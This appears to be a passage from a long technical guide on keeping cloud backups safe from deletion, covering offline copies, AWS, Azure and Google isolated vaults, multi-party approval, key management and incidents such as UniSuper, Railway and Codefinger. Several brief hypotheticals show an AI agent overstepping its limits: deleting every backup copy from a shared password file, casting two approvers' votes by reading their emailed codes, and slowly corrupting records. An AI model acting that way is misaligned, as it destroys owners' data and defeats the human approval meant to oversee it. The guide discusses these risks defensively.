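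This is strong evidence that offline tapes can save data from a runaway program, including one that goes unnoticed for a month. It is weaker evidence about a deliberate attack, because Google's engineers found the right tapes by using a catalogue in the tape backup system that matched files to tapes. If an intruder had deleted the catalogue, the tapes would have survived in the warehouse, but finding 436,223 songs on them would have been much slower. An offline backup therefore needs an offline copy of its catalogue, and of its encryption keys if the tapes are encrypted.

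### The NCSC's offline rule

The first of the four rules in James L's post for the NCSC is "At any given time, are one or more backups offline?" An owner can satisfy it by connecting backups only when necessary and never connecting all of them at once. For example, if two external disks are used on alternate nights, one is always disconnected.

James L correctly concludes that one incident then can't affect all the backups at once, but an intruder can destroy them one at a time. Someone who quietly damages one disk on Monday night and the other on Tuesday night has ruined both, even though the owner followed the rule. A third disk that stays in the drawer for a month would make this much harder.

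Nobody can unplug cloud storage, so a post by James L recommends "digitally" disconnecting it by blocking all connections when no backup is running. According to the post, ransomware that strikes during this time can't reach the storage, which gives the "same level of confidence as unplugging an on-premises storage drive".

That is reasonable for the post's subject, ransomware on an ordinary computer, but too generous as a general claim. The refusal is a setting in the cloud account. An intruder with an administrator's credentials can change that setting remotely, as Storm-0501 did with locks and policies in Azure, but can't remotely plug in a disk. The NCSC's 2024 principles for cloud backups rely less on disconnection and more on refusing destructive requests, which better suits storage that is always online.

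### Does only physical disconnection count?

Some engineers would say that only an unplugged copy is air-gapped, and that using the term for anything else is marketing. They have a good case, because a disconnected tape doesn't depend on the provider's software, the account's settings or the judgement of whoever holds the administrator's password. No online copy protected the mail affected by the Gmail bug, and closing an AWS account defeats even a compliance-mode lock.

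But physical disconnection has drawbacks. In the example above, the newest offline copy could be ten days old. If PocketOS had relied on such a copy alone, its customers could have lost ten days of bookings. With a locked online backup from the previous night, they would have lost a day at most. Restoring from tape is also slower, and the Google Music recovery shows how much can go wrong even for a company that had rehearsed a few weeks earlier. IBM's *What is an air gap?* rates physical air gaps as the most secure type but says they take significant effort to update and restore.

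The strict definition of "offline" is correct, but a company that adopts it would be wrong to give up frequent online backups. Most companies would do best to restore from a locked online copy after an ordinary deletion and keep an older offline copy in case the whole account is lost.

The work also depends heavily on the amount of data. Google needed trucks, but a small company's database may fit on one external disk. An employee could export the database, check the copy and put the disk in a safe in one afternoon each month. The easiest step to forget is unplugging the disk. According to James L, the NCSC has seen many incidents in which ransomware encrypted the backups too, because the drives were still connected.

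## Logical isolation: backups in a separate account or with a separate provider

A backup is logically isolated if the credentials used to run the live (production) systems cannot delete it, change it, make it unreadable or shorten its retention period. The backup stays online, so some credential can still reach it, but that credential should belong to someone who does not hold the production credentials.

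One way to test a backup is to assume that a thief has the most powerful production login and work out what the thief could do to the copy. A backup in another account fails this test if the production administrator can also sign in there, or if its encryption key is in the production account, where the thief could destroy it. Australia's financial regulator, APRA, gave banks and pension funds a similar test in June 2024. According to iTnews' *APRA presses banks, funds to check backup storage and deletion controls*, APRA wrote that no single account or person should be able to modify or delete both production and backup. The word "person" matters because an engineer with a separate login for each account would pass a test that looked only at accounts.

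### How far away to keep the copy

| Where the backup is | What a production administrator can do to it | Who could still destroy both |
|---|---|---|
| Same account | Delete it, unless a lock prevents this | Anyone with an administrator's credential |
| Separate account, same organisation | Nothing, without a login there | Whoever runs the organisation or its sign-in system |
| Separate organisation and sign-in system | Nothing | Someone with logins in both, or the provider |
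| Storage the provider owns | Only what the backup service permits | The provider, or a fault in its software |
| Second provider | Nothing | Someone with logins at both |

An organisation here is a group of cloud accounts that a company manages together. Keeping backups in a separate account within the organisation is safer than keeping everything in a single account, and would probably have saved the snapshots at DataTalks.Club. It protects much less against an intruder who takes over the shared sign-in system. Storm-0501 did this on Azure and then deleted data across several of the victim's subscriptions, roughly Azure's equivalent of accounts.

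The fourth row is hard to rank because it describes who owns the storage rather than who can log in. A customer can use provider-owned storage from the production account, though AWS recommended a separate account when it launched its version in 2024. Most companies would therefore combine the fourth row with the second or third.

In a reference design from May 2026, AWS writes that recovery should not share identities, keys or network paths with production. But the design puts the production account, the recovery account and the restore environment inside one AWS organisation. Organisation-wide policies limit what the recovery account can do, but whoever runs the organisation can change those policies. A retention lock would still protect existing backups from that person, but it would not stop them from cutting off new ones.

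### Which side should move the data

Giving a production program full access to the store in the backup account undoes the separation, because anyone who takes over the program can delete the backups. Production still has to get its data into the account, and full access is an obvious way to allow that.

Instead, the backup side can fetch the data, using a credential that lets it read production, so production needs no credential for the backup store. Azure's backup of virtual machines works much like this. According to Microsoft, the data moves from the machine's disk to the vault over Microsoft's own network, and the service doesn't need access to the customer's virtual network. However, the backup side's credential can now read everything the company has, which makes it valuable to steal. The credential should also be read-only, because if the backup account can delete production data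 as well as its own, someone who steals its credential can again destroy both.

The alternative is to let production write to the store but not delete from it, as James L advised in 2019. AWS makes this possible by treating copying into a vault as a separate permission. In ordinary file storage, a program that is allowed to write files can often overwrite an existing one with the same name, in which case the store also needs versioning or a lock.

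An intruder in production can still stop new backups, whether they go to a separate account or a separate provider. The alarm for a missing backup should therefore run on the backup side, where that intruder can't turn it off.

### AWS's logically air-gapped vault

AWS sells the most complete version of this idea as a single product. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, in its August 2026 edition, describes a vault that customers set up and use as follows:

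1. The company creates the vault, ideally in an account it uses only for recovery. It sets a minimum retention period of at least seven days and also a maximum. AWS rejects any backup whose own retention period falls outside that range.
2. It picks an encryption key, either one that AWS owns (the default) or one of its own. Nobody can change this choice later.
3. AWS locks the vault in compliance mode, so no user can delete a recovery point early. In the documentation's sample output, the lock begins at the same millisecond as the vault, which suggests that there is no cooling-off period of the kind an ordinary Vault Lock has.
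4. A backup plan sends recovery points to the vault. AWS stores the data in an account that belongs to the AWS Backup service. The customer's account holds only the controls.
5. The company shares the vault with other accounts, which it has to name one by one. They can belong to another organisation, but AWS does not allow sharing with an organisation as a whole. An invited account has 12 hours to accept.
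6. If production is lost, a named account restores the data directly from the vault.

Sharing the vault saves time and provides a way around a damaged account. Before this product existed, a company generally had to copy a recovery point into the recovery account and then restore it, and both operations take longer as the data grows. Sharing takes the same time regardless of the amount of data. It is best to share the vault in advance, because doing so requires a working login to the account that owns it. If the company loses that account, it can reach the backups only through an approval team, which it also has to set up beforehand.

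If a vault is encrypted with an AWS-owned key, no customer credential can destroy that key, which removes one of the usual ways to ruin a locked backup. A customer's own key brings the danger back, but AWS notes that regulated organisations often have to control their own keys. AWS still recommends its own keys, and it advises against using a key from the same account except for testing. For real data, it suggests keeping the customer's key in a second organisation that exists only for recovery. A vault's key can't be switched later, so a company that chose badly has to create a new vault and wait for the old backups to expire.

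Older descriptions of the product are now wrong on two points. According to the 2024 launch article, the vault uses AWS-owned keys and holds only second copies of existing backups. On 6 November 2025, AWS (2025) began accepting customers' own keys. Eleven days later, AWS (2025) announced that backups could go straight to the vault, which saves the cost of a second copy. Some types of data, such as S3 files and DynamoDB tables, go there directly, while virtual disks pass through a temporary snapshot. The August 2026 page still calls the product "a secondary vault" in places.

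The vault may also hold less than the customer expects. AWS can't store backups of unencrypted clusters of Aurora, one of its main database services, in this type of vault. It can store backups of some resources, including virtual disks, only if the customer encrypted the original with its own key rather than the default key managed by AWS.

A company's own security tools can also interrupt backup copying. To copy a virtual machine's backup, AWS briefly shares it with an account belonging to its backup service, which is outside the customer's organisation. Many companies run a program that cancels outside sharing, and if it does so before the copy finishes, the copy fails. AWS explains how to exempt its backup service. A company that hasn't done this, and doesn't read its failure reports, might learn of the problem only when it needs the backup.

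### Azure and Google Cloud

Azure Backup also keeps vaulted data in Microsoft's own storage, in a subscription and tenant that Microsoft manages. A tenant is an organisation's directory of users in Microsoft's sign-in system. Customers can reach the data only through backup operations such as a restore.

This applies only to data that has reached the vault. Azure also offers fast restores from snapshots, which stay in the customer's own subscription, according to Microsoft's *How Azure Backup works*. An administrator who sees "Azure Backup" on a list of protections therefore needs to check whether the company's backups are in the vault or exist only as snapshots.

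Microsoft's security overview says that unauthorised users can't tamper with existing backups even in a compromised environment. That is true, but it doesn't cover an intruder with a stolen administrator's credential, whom Azure treats as authorised. Microsoft's more candid advice on protecting backup data warns that unless a second person must approve critical operations, a compromised user with the Backup Contributor role can turn off unlocked immutability and cause data loss. The same advice reserves the label "logically air-gapped vault" for setups with locked immutability or with soft deletion that nobody can switch off, and rates a vault whose protections are all reversible as "Poor". This standard is sensible, and stricter than the phrase "isolated copy" implies.

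Azure's main weakness compared with AWS is that it limits where a company can restore its data. A company that stops trusting its subscription can restore virtual machines into a different one, but only in the same tenant. If intruders controlled the tenant's most powerful account, as Storm-0501 did, the company would first have to regain control of the tenant or trust a restore inside it.

Google Cloud's equivalent is the backup vault. According to Google Cloud's announcement, the data is stored in a project (Google's basic container for cloud resources) that Google manages, where the customer's users can't see it, and it can be accessed only through the backup service. ITOps Times noted that the customer can create the vault in a different project from the one it protects, so the backup survives if the original project disappears.

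Every backup vault has a minimum retention period, from one day to 99 years. According to Google Cloud, the owner can lock that minimum from a chosen date, after which even the project's owner can't reduce it. Before that date, or without a lock, an administrator can still shorten it.

The customer also has to make a permanent choice about which projects the vault may exchange data with. Restricting it to one organisation stops a thief from restoring the company's data into an outside account, but it also stops the company from doing so when it can't safely use its own organisation. Unrestricted access allows both. Google has no setting that allows only a few named outsiders, as AWS's sharing does, so the customer has to decide which risk matters more.

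| | AWS logically air-gapped vault | Azure Backup vaulted data | Google Cloud backup vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the storage | AWS Backup | Microsoft | Google |
| Protection from administrators | Always locked | Only if the owner makes it irreversible | Only if the owner locks the minimum |
| Encryption key | AWS's or the customer's | Microsoft's or the customer's | Google's or the customer's |
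| Restore outside the organisation | Yes, to named accounts | No, for virtual machines | Only if the owner allowed it at the start |

### Is a logical air gap an air gap?

Engineers who count only an unplugged copy as air-gapped can object to the vendors' term "logical air gap" because an air gap means that no path leads to the copy. An online store needs a path to receive backups, so by their definition it has no air gap of any kind.

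This is correct as a point about terminology, and the vendors partly concede it. Microsoft calls its standard vault an "online storage tier" and an "isolated copy" in the same sentence, and AWS describes its gap as "logical rather than network-based".

A production server may be able to send backups over the network without being able to delete them afterwards. For an owner worried about losing data, the more useful question is therefore who can delete the backups. Even tape backups can be destroyed by the courier or by anyone with a key to the cupboard where they are kept.

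The objectors can still reply that an online store relies on software to limit deletion and a tape on a shelf does not. That is true, so an owner needs to know who is left when a logically isolated backup works as designed:

- The provider can delete data or cut off access to it, by mistake or because it believes the customer broke its rules.
- The provider's software can do the same with no person deciding anything. For example, Google Cloud marks a project for deletion as soon as it has no owner, which can happen when somebody deletes the owners' Google accounts. There are exceptions, including for projects with recent activity and those tied to a company's Google Workspace domain, so most business projects should be safe.
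- Shared administrators can destroy both copies if they have credentials on both sides, and so can anyone who steals from them. This includes whoever runs a common sign-in system or the password manager that holds both logins.

A customer can do something about the last of these on its own. It can reduce its exposure to the provider only by keeping a copy elsewhere, which mattered or might have mattered in two well-documented cases.

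### UniSuper: a blank field and a deleted private cloud

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with over 647,000 members in 2024, ran many of its systems on a private cloud at Google. This was a set of servers reserved for UniSuper that ran VMware, software for managing virtual machines. The private cloud disappeared in early May 2024.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) gives the cause. In early 2023, Google staff set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one field blank, so the tool applied a default they didn't know about, a fixed one-year term. When the year ended, Google's system deleted the private cloud without warning, because it sent warnings only for deletions that customers had requested.

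No customer credential played any part in this. Narrower permissions at UniSuper wouldn't have helped, and nor would a second approver there.

Accounts of the recovery differ. In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said that it had duplicated its systems in two geographies and that the deletion removed both copies. It credited backups at "an additional service provider" with minimising the loss of data. Many people concluded that only the outside copy had saved the fund. The Pragmatic Engineer gave this account in *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), which it republished in May 2026.

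Google's later account does not support that version. Google says that the deletion affected one private cloud in a single region, spread over two zones, and that UniSuper's backups in Google's file storage in the same region survived. It describes those backups and some third-party backup software as "instrumental" in the recovery. UniSuper's page now refers readers to Google's account as a clarification. iTnews also corrected its coverage to mention the backups at Google, after Google and UniSuper stressed the part those backups played in the recovery.

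Google has an obvious interest in this version, but UniSuper accepted it, and I would too. "Two geographies" was probably a loose description of two zones. Neither company has said how much data came from each set of backups, so outsiders can't tell whether UniSuper would have lost anything without the second provider.

The backups at Google survived because they were in a different service from the private cloud, and the faulty deletion covered only one service. This separation is weaker than what any second provider offers, and it would not have protected the backups if the blank field had belonged to UniSuper's whole account. Google says that it has withdrawn the tool and that this incident can't happen again. That is believable for this fault but gives little assurance about others.

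Even with backups, staff had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, along with their networks and security settings, and online services were badly affected for about a week.

### Railway: a suspended account

Two years later, on 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the production account of Railway, the host where PocketOS had lost its volume a month earlier. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), an automated action at Google wrongly suspended the account, along with many others, without Google contacting individual customers first.

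Railway noticed the first failures at 22:10 UTC and had access to its account again by 22:29. The report lists the suspension at 22:20, after the first failures, so one of the recorded times must be slightly wrong. Regaining access did not restore what was in the account. The virtual machines had stopped, the last disks weren't ready until 23:54, and the network wasn't restored until after 01:30. The main outage lasted about eight hours.

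Google's side is known mostly through TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). TechRadar learned that Google had found a surge of abuse, mainly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts, and had earlier warned affected users that it might lock them out. This conflicts with Railway's statement that there was no outreach. Both could be true if Google warned the users it suspected and then suspended others at the same time, but neither company has shown that this happened. According to The Register, as quoted by TechRadar, Railway pays Google at least ten million dollars a year, so being a large customer evidently doesn't prevent an automated suspension.

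Railway got all its disks back, and its report mentions no data loss, but for eight hours it could not have known whether it would recover them. A company whose only backups are in a suspended account cannot use them until the suspension ends, however well they are locked. A second account at the same provider might stay open, or the provider might suspend all of the customer's accounts. InfoQ (2026) points out that spreading a system over several regions does not protect against a suspension either.

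Railway also ran customers' programs at AWS and on its own hardware, and those servers kept running after Google's action. But the routing information for reaching them came from a system at Google, and when the stored copies of it expired, visitors got an error. Similarly, a backup at a second provider is of little use during a suspension if its password, encryption key or restore instructions are in the suspended account.

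Railway plans to remove this dependency and to spread its own database across Google, AWS and Railway's hardware. That should keep the service running through another suspension, but it won't replace backups, because replicas copy deletions too.

Railway's customers were in a worse position than Railway. Most had no contract with Google and no way to appeal. They needed Railway's dashboard to reach their backups, and it was down until about 03:00. A customer who had exported a database to storage elsewhere could have started again at another host that night.

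### What a shared credential does to the odds

The chance of losing everything in a year is the chance that something destroys production, multiplied by the chance that the backup then falls too:

P(total loss) = P(production destroyed) × P(backup destroyed, given that production was)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a 5% chance each year of losing its production data. Its backup is in a separate account with separate administrators, and if the production data is lost, there is a 2% chance that the backup is lost too. The chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1% a year.

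Suppose instead that one credential can delete both production and the backup, and that whoever or whatever destroys production also uses it to delete the backup. If production is destroyed, the chance of losing the backup too rises from 2% to 100%. The chance of total loss is then 5% a year, fifty times higher than with a separate account. Over ten years it is about 40%, compared with about 1% for the separate account. The company has the same number of copies in both cases and may well pay the same amount for them.

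The second number is how often the backup store fails in the same disaster that destroyed production, not its general failure rate. The store might fail on its own only once in a thousand years, but sharing an administrator or provider with production can make it far more likely to fail in that disaster.

Real companies are mostly somewhere between the two examples. Suppose that in one of every ten production disasters, the cause is somebody who also controls the backup, such as an engineer with logins on both sides. In the other nine, the backup has its 2% chance of falling. The chance of total loss is then:

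0.05 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.0059, or about 0.6% a year

Most of that comes from the one case in ten. If the company buys a better vault and halves the 2%, the total falls only to about 0.55%. If it instead removes half of the double logins, and this halves the one in ten, the total falls to about 0.35%. Removing a login is also usually cheaper than buying a better vault.

A third copy at a second provider likewise reduces the risk a great deal if a different person administers it. If the same engineer set up all three accounts and keeps the passwords in one file, an AI agent that finds the file can delete all three copies.

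## Divided authority: who may delete, who may restore and who holds the keys

Putting a backup in a separate account helps less if one administrator controls everything in that account. Such a person can usually delete copies, change the retention period, restore backups and control the encryption keys. An organisation can give these powers to different people, or require a second person's consent before anyone uses the dangerous ones.

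| Power | What an insider could do with it | What a mistaken agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting copies | Erase every unlocked recovery point | Delete backups that look like waste during a clean-up |
| Changing retention | Shorten the period and wait for clean copies to expire | Cut 30 days to three to save on storage |
| Restoring | Copy the whole database to an outside account | Restore an old copy over the live data |
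| Controlling keys | Destroy a key, so that even locked copies become unreadable | Remove a key that seems unused |

The risks of granting restore rights and control over keys are easy to underestimate. Anyone who can restore a full backup to a location of their choosing can read everything in it. According to AWS, its key management service keeps no record of how much data a key has encrypted, so someone deleting old keys has to judge from past use whether they are still needed. The key to a yearly archive may go unused for months, and an agent could easily mistake it for an abandoned one.

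Staff may need to restore data at any hour, but they rarely need to delete a backup urgently, because old copies expire automatically. Removing deletion rights from the people who restore data therefore causes very little disruption.

Many companies have not divided this authority. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* explains that an Azure vault administrator acting alone can immediately stop a backup and delete its data. The same person can shorten the soft deletion period, unless the company has made that setting permanent.

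Multi-party approval requires several named people to consent before a sensitive action takes effect. For backups, AWS uses it to give people access to restore data, while Azure uses it mainly to stop people from deleting backups or weakening their protection.

### AWS's approval teams

AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists four backup operations that need a team's consent: opening emergency access to a logically air-gapped vault, revoking that access, attaching an approval team to a vault, and removing the team. Deleting a backup is not on the list, but a logically air-gapped vault doesn't need it there because its compliance lock already blocks early deletion. An approval team does nothing for an ordinary, unlocked vault, though a company that adopts "multi-party approval" might reasonably expect it to protect one.

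AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* and its related guides describe the process as follows:

1. The company creates a second AWS organisation for recovery only. There it turns on IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for staff.
2. An administrator chooses at least three approvers from that service and sets how many must agree, with a minimum of two. The team starts work only if every approver accepts the invitation within 24 hours.
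3. The administrator shares the team with the account that owns the vault and with a recovery account. The vault's owner then attaches the team to the vault.
4. In an emergency, someone in the recovery account requests access. AWS emails the approvers, who sign in to a web portal and see who is asking, from which account and for what.
5. Each approver votes and confirms the vote with a six-digit code that AWS sends by email. The code lasts ten minutes.
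6. When enough approvers have agreed, AWS creates an access point in the recovery account. It holds no data of its own, so nobody can damage the backups through it, but the recovery account can restore from the vault behind it.

Approval does not give anyone a permission they lacked. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* explains that AWS checks the requester's permissions before it asks the approval team, and that the requester must still have them when the team approves the request.

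If too few approvers answer, the request fails. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* says that each request has a 24-hour limit and that a missing response counts as a rejection, so the requester has to start again. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to run test votes to find approvers who have left or stopped reading their email. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends doing so every 90 days.

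An active team also has to approve changes to itself. This stops an intruder from quietly adding approvers, but a badly designed team can get stuck. Suppose a team has three members and needs all three votes. If one leaves the company and loses their login, the other two can't approve a replacement. AWS recommends a threshold below the full number of approvers, which avoids this. Even a healthy team can need up to 48 hours to change its members, according to AWS's *Team health for Multi-party approval*, so the company has to make any changes before an emergency.

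### Azure's Resource Guard

Azure adds a second permission check to the vault through a separate object called a Resource Guard. Anyone carrying out a protected operation needs permission on both the guard and the vault. In Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard*, a backup administrator runs the vault and a different person, the security administrator, owns the guard.

The backup administrator cannot delete old backups without a role on the guard that allows it. The administrator requests the Backup MUA Operator role, the security administrator grants it for a limited time, and the deletion can then go through. Microsoft warns against granting a broader role, because that would also let the backup administrator delete the guard.

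Most companies would handle these requests through Privileged Identity Management, the part of Microsoft's sign-in system that grants roles for a limited time. According to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard in Azure Backup*, the system approves every request automatically if nobody has named an approver. This default is dangerous because a company could finish the setup and see requests pass through an approval system without a second person being involved. Microsoft advises testing that the guard blocks protected operations, and a careful company would also check that requests wait for a person's approval.

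A guard always covers switching off soft deletion and removing the guard's own protection. By default it also covers deleting backups, shortening retention, making backups less frequent, stopping them and disabling immutability, but the security administrator can exempt any of these.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the guard covers restores. The main table of protected operations doesn't include them, but according to Microsoft's advice for the Chinese edition of Azure, the guard covers both restores and changes to encryption settings. The table is more specific and so more likely to be right, but a company should try a restore without the extra role before relying on either.

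An Azure approval also permits more than an AWS one. AWS approvers consent to one operation, which then runs automatically. An Azure approver instead grants the backup administrator a temporary role, which allows protected operations on every vault tied to that Resource Guard. An administrator approved to shorten one retention policy can therefore also delete other backups until the role expires, and so can an agent working in the administrator's session.

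If the security administrator is on holiday, protected operations stay blocked. This is usually tolerable, because most of them destroy something or weaken a protection. The guard's location matters more. Microsoft rates a guard in a separate tenant as safest and one in the same subscription as weakest. An intruder who takes over the company's whole tenant, as Storm-0501 did, could probably grant itself the role if the guard were in that tenant.

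### Lockout and closed accounts

An intruder who can't delete the backups may still keep the owner from reaching them. In a scenario AWS describes, someone gains root access to the backup account or to the account that manages the organisation. The locked backups are safe, but the company needs AWS Support to regain access. An approval team attached beforehand gives the company another way to reach the data, through an organisation the intruder doesn't control. The intruder can't detach the team, because that also requires a vote.

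Closing an account is a more drastic way to lock out its owner. AWS lets only the root user close a standalone account, and only through its website, so an agent holding ordinary API keys can't do it. Accounts inside an organisation are more exposed because an administrator of the organisation can close them by command. AWS limits these closures to 10% of the accounts in any 30 days, but the limit is never lower than ten, so a company with nine member accounts could lose all of them in one day.

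A closed account enters AWS's 90-day post-closure period. Other accounts that had permission to use its resources should lose that access at once, so sharing a vault in advance probably doesn't help. With multi-party approval, according to AWS, an approval team can still open the closed account's isolated vault, and the company can restore or copy the backups until the 90 days are over, after which they are inaccessible.

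The owner can also reopen the account during this period by contacting AWS Support. But AWS requires payment of any outstanding balance within 30 days of closure, so a company that owes money may have only one month to reopen it instead of three.

When an account closes, its encryption keys become inaccessible. If the company encrypted the vault with its own key from that account, the approval team might gain access to the vault, but nobody could read the backups. Using an AWS-owned key, or a customer key in another organisation, avoids this.

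The approval team matters most to companies that save money by sending backups straight to an isolated vault without keeping a second copy. According to AWS's *Primary backups to logically air-gapped vaults*, this vault must be in the same account and region as the data. Closing that account would cut off access to both the original and its only backup, so AWS recommends multi-party approval for anyone who backs up this way.

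The NCSC would have the backup service reject any access policy that leaves a single account in control, so that an attacker has to take over several accounts. AWS's approval teams provide most of this protection, but only for customers who set them up.

### Who holds the encryption key

The customer's insiders and agents can't reach a provider-owned key. However, the customer can't withdraw the key if it stops trusting the provider, and it sees less of how the key is used.

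A company that must manage its own key can at least divide control over it. An AWS guide recommends separate roles for administering, using and deleting a key. The backup program gets only the role that uses the key, so an intruder who takes over the program can't delete the key.

AWS also imposes a waiting period before it destroys a key. The default is 30 days, but whoever requests the deletion can choose as few as seven. An insider would naturally choose seven, so a company that has locked its backups for 30 days might have only a week to save them.

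During that week the key doesn't work, but anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion. AWS notes that scheduling a deletion may not immediately affect systems that have already unlocked their data, so a live database may keep running normally, without any warning that its key is due to be destroyed. AWS suggests an alarm that goes off when someone tries to use such a key, but an alarm on the deletion request itself would go off sooner.

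AWS's example policy blocks users from scheduling an encryption key's deletion unless they have signed in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. This would stop someone who had stolen only a long-lived access key, but probably not an agent working in a session that an engineer had opened with a second factor that morning.

Azure's 90-day wait is longer but easier to avoid. According to Microsoft, the creator of a key vault can set the wait as low as seven days, and purge protection, which stops anyone from ending it early, is off by default. A company that encrypts backups with its own Azure key should turn on purge protection.

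The NCSC's suggestion of a paper copy in a safe works well if the company's own software encrypts the backups before uploading them, because the printed key is then enough to decrypt them. It is much less useful with AWS's key service. A customer can import key material that it generated itself, and if someone deletes only that material, the customer can import it again from paper. But if someone deletes the whole key, AWS says that the same material in a new key will not decrypt the old data, at least for the symmetric keys normally used for backups, so the backups would be lost despite the paper copy.

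### Codefinger: a key the victim never had

*Abusing AWS Native Services*, published by the security firm Halcyon in January 2025, describes a ransomware campaign against S3 by a group the firm named Codefinger. The attackers used stolen AWS credentials and an S3 feature that encrypts files with a key the customer supplies. They encrypted victims' files with a key the victims did not hold and demanded payment for it. AWS doesn't keep such keys, so there was no waiting period during which anyone could recover the key.

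The Record's *‘Codefinger’ hackers encrypting Amazon cloud storage buckets* reports only two victims, both software developers that ran on AWS, and says the attackers marked files for deletion within seven days to hurry the victims. AWS saw more such activity than Halcyon did. Its *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* describes an increase across customers and says automatic defences stopped a high percentage of attempts.

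According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), victims who had turned on versioning could restore earlier versions of their files. This worked only if the attackers hadn't deleted those versions too, which a compliance lock would have prevented. Halcyon wrote that victims had no known way to recover the data without paying, which was true of the encrypted files themselves but not of every victim's data.

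Tighter control over the company's own keys would not have helped, because the attackers used their own. According to *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), AWS began switching off the feature they exploited in April 2026, both for new buckets and for existing buckets in accounts that held no files encrypted this way. Accounts that already used the feature keep their old settings on existing buckets, so their owners still need to block it wherever they don't use it.

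### Hard cases for the two-person rule

Requiring a second approver does not protect backups if both people want them deleted. Two insiders do sometimes act together, as the Akhter brothers did, and only a lock that nobody can override stops colluding administrators from deleting the copies. On Azure, a backup administrator and a security administrator who cooperate can delete everything that isn't permanently locked. On AWS, approvers who collude with a requester could open the vault and steal its contents, but the lock would still prevent deletion. Adding approvers can increase the risk of collusion if the threshold stays at two, because a team of three contains three possible pairs and a team of ten contains 45.

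Honest approvers may also approve requests out of habit. AWS shows them the details of each request, but nothing requires them to read these, and AWS doesn't email them the outcome. The 90-day tests could encourage the habit, since approvers get used to requests that turn out to be drills. Azure's approvers are probably at greater risk, because routine changes to backup schedules can need their approval. Someone who has approved 20 harmless changes this month is unlikely to study the next one. A company could exempt some routine operations from the guard, or require the approver to phone the requester before approving a deletion.

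An AI agent could defeat the rule without persuading anyone. If two approvers both let an agent work in their web browsers, it could request access to the vault and cast both votes. Emailed codes make this harder. AWS (2026) introduced them in February to stop sign-in administrators from impersonating approvers, and in May AWS (2026) announced them for votes on isolated vaults. But many agents can read their user's email and could find and enter the codes, so two votes with valid codes don't prove that two people agreed. Approvers should therefore vote from accounts and devices that no agent can use. Azure can require multifactor authentication before it temporarily grants a role, which helps if the second factor is a physical device that the approver holds.

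If ransomware has taken down the company's mail server, the approvers won't get the emails containing the request and the code. They need email addresses that don't depend on the systems they are trying to recover.

The delay does the most harm when a restore is needed at three in the morning. AWS says that multi-party approval may be a poor choice for operations that must happen immediately. AWS also keeps all approval teams in its Northern Virginia region, and its *Multi-party approval* (2025) warns that problems there may delay approvals for vaults elsewhere. Most night-time restores don't need a vote, however. If someone has deleted a database but the company still controls the account that owns the vault, one engineer can restore it from the vault without the team's approval. The team is needed when the company has lost that account, which causes longer delays than the vote.

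The size of the team affects both the protection and the delay. Suppose each approver has a 60% chance of answering within an hour at night, and an intruder has a 2% chance each year of gaining control of any one approver's login and email. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Votes needed | Chance of approval within an hour | Yearly chance that an intruder controls enough votes |
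|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 60% | 2% |
| 2 of 3 | 65% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 3 | 22% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 0.38% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.008% |

With these invented numbers, requiring three votes out of five is faster and safer than relying on one person. Requiring all three members of a small team to approve is safer still, but the vote would fail on most nights. Two out of five suits a company that fears a long outage more than a stolen copy, since the AWS vote opens the vault for reading and can't lead to deletion.

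The last column depends heavily on the assumption that the approvers' logins are compromised independently. If one administrator can reset all five approvers' passwords and read their mail, an intruder needs only that administrator's login, and the yearly chance returns to about 2% however many votes the rule requires. AWS recommends an outside identity provider so that the person who runs the AWS sign-in service doesn't also control the approvers' passwords.

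## How long to keep copies and what they cost

A backup that nobody can delete is still useless if it was made after the damage. The retention period therefore limits how late an owner can notice the damage and still recover, and every extra day of retention costs money.

### A full set of backups with nothing in them

In mid-2026 a Railway customer found that the production database behind a dental website had no rows. Two locked daily backups remained, from 24 and 25 April, each about 1.1 gigabytes. mycal2 reports in *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* that every attempt to restore one created a new volume that never attached to the database and vanished after about 20 minutes.

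Railway found a fault in its restore process, and on 20 June it told the customer that both backups were intact. Five days later it said that the rows had disappeared before the oldest backup, so every backup was a copy of an empty database. Its engineers rebuilt most of the records, including those of nine dental practices, from deleted data still on the disk. They couldn't rebuild some photo galleries and opening hours. Railway gave the customer $50 in credit but never explained in the thread what had emptied the database.

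The missing data was not apparent from the size of the backups, probably because the deleted rows still took up space on the disk. Anyone can export a Postgres database, so the customer's complaint that Railway offered no way to make independent copies wasn't quite right, but exports from the same dates would have been empty too. The customer needed an older copy, or a restore test that checked the contents of a recent one.

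Slow corruption by an agent may be harder to recognise than an empty database. Suppose an agent tidies a company's customer records every night and spoils a different 0.1% of them each time. The website keeps working and no alarm goes off. Someone notices after 60 nights, when 6% of the records are wrong. If the company keeps daily backups for 35 days, it has no clean copy, because even the oldest contains 25 nights of damage.

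That oldest copy still holds good versions of the records that the agent spoiled in the last 35 nights, which is 58% of the damage. Repairing the rest takes a copy from before the agent started. Even then, the company wouldn't want to restore the whole database, because it would lose 60 days of orders. It would have to repair the records one at a time, skipping those that customers had changed themselves. A log of the agent's edits might then be nearly as useful as the old backup.

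Google took 29 days to notice that its Music service was deleting songs. Mistakes by agents may well take longer to find than ransomware attacks, because there is no ransom note to alert the victim.

### Keeping a number of copies or keeping them for a time

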